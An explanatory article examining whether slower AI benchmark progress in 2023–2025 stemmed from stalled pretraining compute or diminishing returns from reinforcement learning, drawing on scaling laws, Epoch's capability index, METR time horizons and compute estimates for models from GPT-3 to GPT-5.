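# Whether limited pretraining compute or diminishing returns from reinforcement learning explains slower AI benchmark progress

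## How pretraining and reinforcement learning each improve a model

Large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. They get most of their abilities from two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents and code. In reinforcement learning (RL), the pretrained model then attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Both stages use a great deal of computation, or "compute", which researchers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

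From late 2024, many observers said that frontier models, the most capable of their time, were improving more slowly on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. One explanation was that developers had stopped making their pretraining runs much larger. The competing explanation was that reinforcement learning, by then the main use of extra training compute, gives poor returns that shrink as developers use more compute. Data from 2026 suggest that progress sped up, so the dispute is mostly about 2023 to 2025 and about what could slow progress next.

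### Pretraining

A pretraining run starts with text, which a program called a tokenizer cuts into tokens. These are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and about 23 billion tokens of scraped web pages, a small corpus by present standards. They set aside 660 million of those tokens for testing.

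At each training step, the model receives a batch of passages, in that study usually 512 passages of 1,024 tokens each. At every position, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and computes an error, called the loss. The model's weights, also called parameters, are the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned. The program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Repeating this step many times, typically 250,000 in Kaplan and colleagues' study, produces a base model.

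Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model, given the first three words, assigns "chocolate" a probability of 0.25, the loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.25, or about 1.39. The loss would be 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 4.61 at 0.01. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all the tokens of a text that the model has not seen, and lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, so a loss of 1.39 corresponds to a perplexity of 4, roughly as if the model were choosing evenly among four candidate tokens.

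Predicting text well draws on other skills, since a system that can follow a proof or a program can predict its next line much more easily. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as the training of a compressor, because good predictions allow shorter encodings of a text. He regards the other methods as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that pretraining creates. The commentator thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is hard to compare between companies because different tokenizers, data sets and training regimens give different scores.

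Kaplan and colleagues estimate that pretraining takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per training token, two for making the prediction and four for calculating changes to the weights. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers can scale up a training run by using a bigger model, more text or both.

### The pretraining scaling law

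As compute grows, the loss falls along a regular curve. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted one formula to models of images, video and mathematical problems. Written for compute, it is

L(C) = E + (C₀/C)^a

Here L(C) is the loss of a model trained with C FLOP and a sensible balance between model size and data. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute. Text is partly unpredictable, so no reader can be certain which word follows "I really like". The second term is the reducible loss, which more training can still remove. C₀ is the amount of compute at which the reducible loss equals 1, and the exponent a determines how steeply the reducible loss falls as compute grows.

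With invented values of E = 1.5, C₀ = 10^22 FLOP and a = 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.1, or about 0.79.

| Compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 1.000 | 2.500 | – |
| 10^23 | 0.794 | 2.294 | 0.206 |
| 10^24 | 0.631 | 2.131 | 0.163 |
| 10^25 | 0.501 | 2.001 | 0.130 |
| 10^26 | 0.398 | 1.898 | 0.103 |

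Every tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the remaining loss, so each successive reduction is smaller. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP takes a thousand times as much additional compute as going from 10^22 to 10^23 and lowers the loss by half as much. The reduction per additional FLOP shrinks much faster than the reduction per tenfold increase. The slope of the curve is −a(C₀/C)^a / C, so at ten times the compute, one additional FLOP lowers the loss by only about 8% as much.

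Measured exponents for language are small. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.05 in a fit without a floor term, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The curve is still regular enough for planning. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used a formula of the same type, fitted to smaller models with up to 10,000 times less compute, to accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. This success is empirical and has no theoretical guarantee. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, warns that slopes differ between experimental regimes and that the law is a local model, not a universal theorem.

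Even in a trivial learning problem, loss consists of a floor plus an excess that shrinks with more data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) derives the expected loss for a learner that only estimates how often each of V items occurs, from D samples. This loss is the entropy of the true distribution (the unpredictability that no learner can remove) plus approximately (V − 1)/(2D). The excess is inversely proportional to the amount of data, so it shrinks much faster than anything researchers see in language.

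It is uncertain how close current models are to the floor. Henighan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they could not meaningfully estimate the floor even with the largest language models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports a fitted floor of 0.317 nats per byte on recent text (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms), against a loss of 0.334 for the best model in the comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. By those figures, only about 5% of that model's loss is reducible. But the 0.317 figure comes from curve fitting, and the measured loss establishes only that the true floor is no higher than 0.334.

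A model can still gain useful abilities when its loss has little room left to fall. Henighan and colleagues retrained image-generating models to classify images. Classification kept improving with model size even where the generative loss had nearly levelled off, and they suggested that much of the meaning may lie in the "last few bits". Benchmark gains therefore need not shrink in proportion to improvements in loss. The scaling law describes prediction error, so claims about useful ability need separate evidence.

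### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or complete tasks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that reinforcement learning adds abilities such as solving science problems, writing code and being a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. In Raschka's account, by contrast, pretraining supplies knowledge and later training lets the model access it.

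The form of RL that matters most here uses verifiable rewards, which are scores a program can assign by checking, for example, whether a final answer is correct or whether software passes a test. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup for mathematics. For each update, the system draws 48 problems and the model makes 16 separate attempts at each, for a total of 768 scored attempts. Each attempt may contain up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning followed by up to 2,048 tokens of solution.

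The algorithm then calculates the "advantage" of each of the 16 attempts, meaning its score minus the average score for that problem. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Many recipes also divide the advantage by the spread of the scores. The update makes the tokens in correct attempts more probable and those in wrong attempts less probable, with a limit on how strongly a single update can change these probabilities. The updated model then writes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

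If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. This kind of RL therefore needs a starting model that sometimes solves some of the tasks, and a supply of tasks that the model has not yet mastered. Pass rates also cannot exceed 100%, and Khatri and colleagues fit RL progress with an S-shaped curve that flattens at a ceiling, instead of the power law used for pretraining.

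### Inference compute

Inference compute is the compute a trained model uses to answer. By the same counting rule, each token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 6 × 10^13 FLOP for a 300-token reply. If it first writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as much. Developers use RL to train reasoning models to write out a long chain of thought like this before they answer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a system that sometimes replies quickly and sometimes thinks for longer, plus a "pro" version that reasons at greater length for more accurate answers.

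The effect of RL is hard to measure because a model that scores higher afterward may have become better at choosing each step or may simply write more steps per question, and usually both have happened. A developer pays for training once but pays for the extra tokens on every question.

### The two explanations as predictions

Diminishing returns per unit of compute are normal in both stages, so they don't explain a slowdown by themselves. Pretraining had them throughout the years of fast progress, and developers compensated by multiplying compute. In the illustration above, a developer who raises compute tenfold every two years reduces the loss by 0.163 in one two-year period and by 0.130 in the next, so progress slows only gently. A marked slowdown requires either slower growth in compute or a worse curve than before. If the same developer takes four years over the next tenfold increase,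 the average pace is half what it would have been over two years. A shortage of fresh text would worsen the pretraining curve by leaving only the model to grow, since Kaplan and colleagues found that returns drop when only the model or only the data set grows.

If limited pretraining compute explains the slowdown, base models should stall when pretraining compute stops growing and improve when scaling resumes. The explanation is wrong if base models kept improving at the old rate through the slow period, or if much larger training runs bring no improvement. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, finds that the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This fits a stall followed by a recovery, but it doesn't show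 that compute was the cause, because better methods also lower the loss.

If diminishing returns from RL explain the slowdown, each tenfold increase in RL compute on the same base model should add less than the one before. Shrinking gains alone are not enough to show this, because gains from pretraining shrink in the same way and any score flattens as it nears 100%. To explain a slowdown, the gains from RL must shrink too quickly for growth in RL compute to make up for it, while the test still has room for improvement. Steady gains over several tenfold increases would count against this explanation.

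The two explanations can be hard to separate. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model reached a higher performance ceiling under the same RL recipe, so a stall in pretraining could look like disappointing returns from RL. Comparing successive products will not show which explanation is right, since developers usually change the base model and the amount of RL together. Changes in algorithms, data, or the inference compute used per answer could also produce an apparent slowdown or hide a real one, as could faults in the measurements.

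## Whether benchmark progress has slowed

### The slowdown reports of 2024 and 2025

*Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (Booth, 2024), an article in TIME, collected news reports from November 2024 that larger models were disappointing the companies building them. Reuters and Bloomberg described diminishing returns from scaling at leading AI companies. The Information wrote that Orion, an unreleased OpenAI model, had failed to meet expectations in internal tests. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and once a firm believer in scaling, said that the gains from bigger models had plateaued, and the critic Gary Marcus said that the field had hit a wall. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered that "there is no wall", and Anthropic said it had seen no deviation from the scaling laws.

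Booth points out that people on all sides had something to gain. Anthropic depended on continued progress, while Sutskever had just founded a company with less computing power than its rivals. Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, gave Booth a less dramatic explanation. GPT-4 had arrived 33 months after GPT-3 and used roughly 100 times the compute, and only 19 months had passed since GPT-4's release. Another hundredfold step would take up to a million GPUs, the chips used for training, more than any known cluster had. Sevilla also had the impression that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected an enormous leap, so an ordinary improvement disappointed them.

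OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 had the largest pretraining runs then known. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) says that neither seemed qualitatively much better than models trained with far less compute. But it also says that GPT-4.5 was substantially better than OpenAI's other models in many respects, and that OpenAI probably had not applied RL to it very effectively, because RL is inconvenient on a model of that size.

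OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 to a muted reception. Its name suggested a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many users found it only modestly different from o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. A model can disappoint people even when the pace of improvement hasn't changed, so testing for a slowdown requires a measure that covers several years.

### A common scale for models and benchmarks

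A new benchmark is often so hard that the best models score near zero. Within a few years, sometimes months, the best models score near 100% and the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, which researchers call saturation. Progress on a saturated benchmark looks slow even if the models are improving quickly.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine many benchmarks into one long series. Epoch AI uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The statistical model is

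score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and the slope α_b determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The table shows predicted scores on an easy benchmark (D = 0) and a hard one (D = 4), using invented values and a slope of 1 for both.

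| Capability of the model | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 27% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% |

Capability rises by one unit in each row. The last increase raises the score by about one percentage point on the easy benchmark and 23 on the hard one, so someone who watched only the easy benchmark would conclude that progress had stopped.

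Nobody can observe capability or difficulty directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated all the values together. After dropping models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, they had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They used a least-squares fit, with a small penalty on extreme values, to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' results link their benchmarks. The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, so it assumes no trend over time.

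The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does multiplying them all by a positive constant and dividing the slopes by that constant. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. In the published ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

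A single number also can't show which tasks a model is better or worse at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images. They also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them so far.

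### Epoch's tests for acceleration

Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew about 90% faster from April 2024 onward than in the two years before.

A line with a bend will fit almost any series better than a straight line, so a good fit is weak evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a stricter test, which measures how well each curve predicts the performance of models left out of the fit. Epoch compared eight candidates: a straight line, a line with at most one break, two separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that bend upward (a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date).

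For the ECI, Epoch first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and predicted all later scores. It then added one observation at a time, refitting and predicting again until it had used all the data. It ranked the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each cutoff. Epoch also repeated the analysis with the data prepared in four different ways, one of which prevents a burst of frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

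It applied the test to four measures:

| Measure | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | many benchmarks combined | accelerated |
| METR time horizon (logarithm) | length of tasks that models complete | accelerated |
| Combined maths index | several mathematics benchmarks | accelerated |
| WeirdML V2 index | unusual machine-learning coding problems | no sign of acceleration |

Across the three measures that accelerated, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models had. Several of the upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so the test supports an acceleration but doesn't establish its exact shape. Only the broken line and the two separate lines could have represented a slowdown, but the upward-bending curves would have predicted badly if progress had slowed.

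WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch suggests that recent RL training has not focused on these conditions, but also warns that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change in trend reliably. The three measures that accelerated focus on programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and RL is easiest to apply. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

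Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with 6 for the non-reasoning models before them. GPT-5 disappointed many people, but it scored 150.0 when the trend predicted 150.1.

RL's share of the acceleration is harder to determine, because more RL, longer written reasoning and greater inference compute all arrived within a few months of each other, and Epoch does not try to separate their effects. Some of the acceleration also came before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The break that Epoch found in the ECI was five months earlier. Between February and October 2024, the best score among models that Epoch classes as non-reasoning rose from 126.5 to 134.3, or about 12 points a year. Each score is uncertain by several points,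 so a rate over eight months is rough, but it is close to the later pace of the reasoning models. Developers may already have been using some RL with verifiable rewards on the non-reasoning models, or may have improved pretraining.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR estimates the time horizon by recording how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, most of them in software, and testing the model on those tasks.

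METR estimated in 2025 that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. In January 2026, it revised the estimate using more long tasks and found faster growth among recent models.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 (original estimate) | about 7 months | about 3 times |
| 2024 and 2025 (revised tasks) | about 4 months | about 8 times |
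| 2025 only (revised tasks) | about 3 months | about 16 times |

Epoch's analysis also found a break in this series in October 2024, when progress accelerated by 40%. That alone would shorten a 7-month doubling time to 5 months. The remaining difference shows how much the result depends on the task version and the starting date of the fit.

METR estimated a time horizon of about 6.5 hours for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR has few tasks that take people that long, so both estimates are very uncertain, and one model can shift the short-term trend considerably.

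### Separate speed-ups at OpenAI and Anthropic

A trend in the best scores can hide differences between companies, because only one company holds the best score at any moment. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) separated the ECI by developer in November 2026. In this reading, the acceleration of 2024 was specific to OpenAI, which set most of the records at the time. Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024 but did in late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once and was fairly steady before and after.

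From this, nostalgebraist infers that both breaks have the same cause, large-scale RL for reasoning, which came later at Anthropic. Many people attribute the later break to coding agents that help Anthropic's researchers, but nobody proposed that explanation for OpenAI's break in 2024, when agents were much weaker. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration, one might expect the overall pace to have doubled twice, and nostalgebraist sees no sign of that.

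Epoch's published scores allow a rough check. The table gives each company's average annual gain in ECI points before and after August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. The earlier period starts with o1-mini (September 2024) for OpenAI and Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) for Anthropic.

| Company and last model counted | Before August 2025 | After August 2025 |
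|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, to GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 15 | 17 |
| Anthropic, to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 13 | 21 |
| Anthropic, to Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 13 | 16 |

OpenAI's pace hardly changed, while Anthropic's rose by about 70%, which supports the claim that the second break came largely from Anthropic. But without one model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's increase is about 30%.

The timing also fits poorly with nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and it scored 7.5 points higher than the company's best model of the previous October. If RL also caused the break in late 2025, Anthropic must have greatly expanded RL training well after first using it for reasoning models.

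The main support for the rival explanation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI assistance caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

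This evidence is hard for outsiders to weigh. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny relays two possible reasons for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

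Writers also disagree about whether Anthropic's progress became faster or jumped once, with Mythos, a model family above its Opus line. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that the public models alone could support a single jump, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. Including their scores raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data well.

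The two explanations could both be partly right. METR itself thinks factors other than AI assistance contributed to the late-2025 acceleration, and its 80% figure refers to the situation a year later. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had judged that AI made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. Large-scale RL could have started Anthropic's acceleration and AI assistance could have sustained it, but the public scores are not enough to separate these effects.

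In either case, RL appears to have produced large gains when OpenAI first applied it on a large scale, and OpenAI's scores then rose at a steady rate for about a year and a half. This counts against a sharp drop in the overall benefit from RL during that period. It does not rule out diminishing returns, because OpenAI could have kept a steady pace by using more and more compute for RL.

### Whether "faster" depends on the scale

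All of these comparisons assume that a point gained in 2023 represents as much progress as a point gained in 2026, but no one has a unit of AI capability that would guarantee this. Stretching some parts of the scale more than others would keep every model in the same order but could turn a straight trend line into a curve. The ECI's zero and unit are also arbitrary, but changing them would not affect the comparison, because the ratio between 14 and 6 points a year would stay the same.

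Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with ECI score, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Steady progress on the ECI therefore appears as exponential growth in hours. Between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew by more than five hours, almost as much as in the whole history of AI up to GPT-5.2. The same two models are less than two points apart on the ECI, and neither scale is a truer measure of capability than the other.

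The spacing of ECI scores comes from the S-shaped curve in the formula. If two benchmarks have the same slope, going from 50% to 73% on one counts as the same gain in capability as going from 88% to 95% on the other. A curve of a different shape could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. The ECI and the time horizon are also not fully independent, since both rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers, and benchmark designers choose tasks that suit the models available at the time. A change in how people built benchmarks in 2024 could have produced a break in both trends.

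This objection weakens precise claims, such as a 90% acceleration, more than the general finding that progress sped up. The measured rate rose from 6 to 14 points a year. If progress was actually steady, a point at the upper end of the ECI must represent less than half as much progress as a point at the lower end. That is possible, but there is no particular reason to expect it. The method also does not always produce an acceleration, since Epoch found none when it applied nearly the same model to WeirdML. The objection applies equally to claims that progress has slowed.

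### Where progress was slower

The clearest slow period on the ECI came before the reports of a slowdown. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later the best score was only 126.5, for Claude 3 Opus. The uncertainty on each score is about four points, so the true gain could have been larger, but nothing released in that year was clearly better than GPT-4. Other developers were catching up during this period. Anthropic's Claude 2 had scored 119.5 in July 2023, seven points below Claude 3 Opus.

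Diminishing returns from RL cannot explain this lull, because RL on verifiable tasks had not yet become a major use of compute. A pause in the growth of pretraining or the normal wait between generations of models could explain it. Cotra and Denain found that the loss of OpenAI's base models was also falling slowly in these years, and it continued to do so through 2025, long after ECI scores had begun to rise faster. If there was a slowdown in 2024 and 2025, it was in pretraining and does not appear in the combined benchmarks.

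This helps explain the disappointment with GPT-4.5. It scored 137.6 on the ECI, about 8 points above the best version of GPT-4o and higher than any earlier non-reasoning model. But o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released two months earlier, had already reached 142.7. GPT-4.5's very large pretraining run produced a real improvement, but a smaller one than RL and longer reasoning had produced.

Individual companies had slow stretches too. Anthropic's best score rose only 2.6 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, a pace of about 6 points a year. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 raised the overall record during those months, so the trend across companies did not slow.

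Progress may be slower when models are held to a higher success rate. METR usually reports the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, but it also estimates the length for 80% success. From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% time horizon rose by about a quarter, from 55 to 70 minutes, while the 50% time horizon rose by about 80%. Reliability may be improving more slowly than the ability to complete a long task on some attempts, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

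The most recent pause in Epoch's data is short. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and no model had beaten it by mid-August. The trend line had reached 164.5 by then, but the record was still inside Epoch's 90% prediction interval. Progress continued along the same line after a longer pause in early 2025, when more than three months passed between the records set by o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

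## How much compute went into pretraining and reinforcement learning

Companies rarely publish how much compute they use, so most figures for named models are outside estimates. For a closed model, estimators usually multiply four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × utilization × training time in seconds

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves, usually 30 to 40% for large runs. All four quantities are uncertain, and the high and low estimates for one model can differ by a factor of five.

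### Pretraining from GPT-3 to GPT-4.5

OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its pretraining took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI did not publish the same numbers for GPT-4, but leaked data cited in Transformer's article *Where have the really big AI models gone* suggest that it trained the model on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so at 40% utilization the total is about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, uses a similar figure of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 65 times GPT-3's compute.

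Epoch AI estimates, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilization, these ranges give between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Nesov's estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP is near the middle and is 15 times GPT-4's compute. OpenAI pretrained GPT-4 in 2022 and GPT-4.5 in 2024, so the compute in its largest pretraining run grew about fourfold a year. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models across the industry has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

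OpenAI therefore kept enlarging its biggest pretraining run in 2023 and 2024, but pretraining compute hardly grew for the models that led the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied training compute by more than 50 over that period. Some companies trained larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, but these did not clearly beat the best smaller ones.

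| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | published size and data |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | leaked chip count and duration |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1–5 × 10^25 | Epoch AI's range |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | reported cost |
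| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1.2–5.7 × 10^26 | chip count and duration |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | speculative |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate |

The Claude figures come from Epoch AI and are weak evidence. Epoch inferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compute from its benchmark scores, so using that number to test whether compute explains benchmark scores would be circular. Anthropic's comments that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars are compatible with anything from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Outside estimates for later Claude models may be too high, since Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP. That total includes RL, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*.

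### GPT-5's smaller training run

Each earlier generation of GPT used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, but GPT-5 did not. Epoch AI's central estimate for its training is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a sixth of Nesov's figure for GPT-4.5. Epoch is uncertain about the exact numbers but thinks GPT-4.5 very likely used more.

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5's size, training data or RL compute, so any estimate has to start from a guess about the base model. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, reports that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. Redwood Research had guessed in May 2025 that o3 started from GPT-4.1 instead. Nesov later concluded that the two accounts are compatible, because GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5 probably all build on GPT-4o's original pretraining run, with some extra training on newer text.

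If that is correct, GPT-5's pretraining took between 1 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Even at the top of that range, RL would have had to use 1.4 times as much compute as pretraining for GPT-5's total to match the lowest estimate for GPT-4.5, and five times as much to match Nesov's estimate. Both are possible, but the ratio of RL to pretraining compute was far lower in OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. The conclusion that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 is therefore fairly secure, even though the estimate of GPT-5's total could be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction.

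Epoch AI's totals, which cover pretraining and later training, also leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text written by other models. For Microsoft's small model phi-4, this was equivalent to about a quarter of the pretraining compute. If OpenAI used a large model to write training data for GPT-5, the usual count would omit that model's compute.

A smaller final run also doesn't mean OpenAI spent less on developing the model. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Most of this money does not go to final training runs. GPT-4.5's final run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the 2024 total, at the highest of Epoch's values for chip count, duration and price ($3 per H100-hour). The rest of the 2024 spending went to other models and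 experiments.

### Why OpenAI used a smaller base model

Epoch's main explanation is that OpenAI got more from RL for the same money. Until September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. Tripling the later training therefore added little to total compute, and with the new reasoning methods it helped at least as much as tripling pretraining. Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training performs about as well as one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning training. The tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies by benchmark.

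That explains why a smaller model could beat GPT-4.5, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the same RL to GPT-4.5. Epoch argues that RL needs many experiments and a large supply of good tasks, and that experiments on a larger model take more time and compute. OpenAI had little time because Anthropic's models had been ahead at coding and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

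Large models are also expensive to serve. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page in Glenn Lockwood's online notes, OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. At those prices, a 30,000-token chain of reasoning would cost $4.50 with GPT-4.5 and $0.45 with GPT-4o. Epoch is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have served a small model trained to imitate a large one, a method called distillation.

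OpenAI lacked the hardware for a much larger run. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. He said at least 200,000 of them would be needed for a run of 10^27 FLOP, the size the old trend implied for GPT-5. With 90 days of training at 40% utilization, the formula above gives about 320,000 H100s. By one estimate, 44% of OpenAI's compute was serving users, which left the equivalent of 280,000 GPUs for all training and research. OpenAI would have had to stop its other research for three months and possibly split the run across several sites, which is less efficient.

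OpenAI could have built GPT-5 on a base model as large as GPT-4.5, since it already had one, but chose not to. It could not reasonably have pretrained a model at 10^27 FLOP by the summer of 2025 because it lacked the hardware, a shortage caused partly by how fast it had already scaled. By You's calculation, training a hundredfold larger model every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold every year, which he considers unrealistic. Doing so every three years would require about fivefold annual growth.

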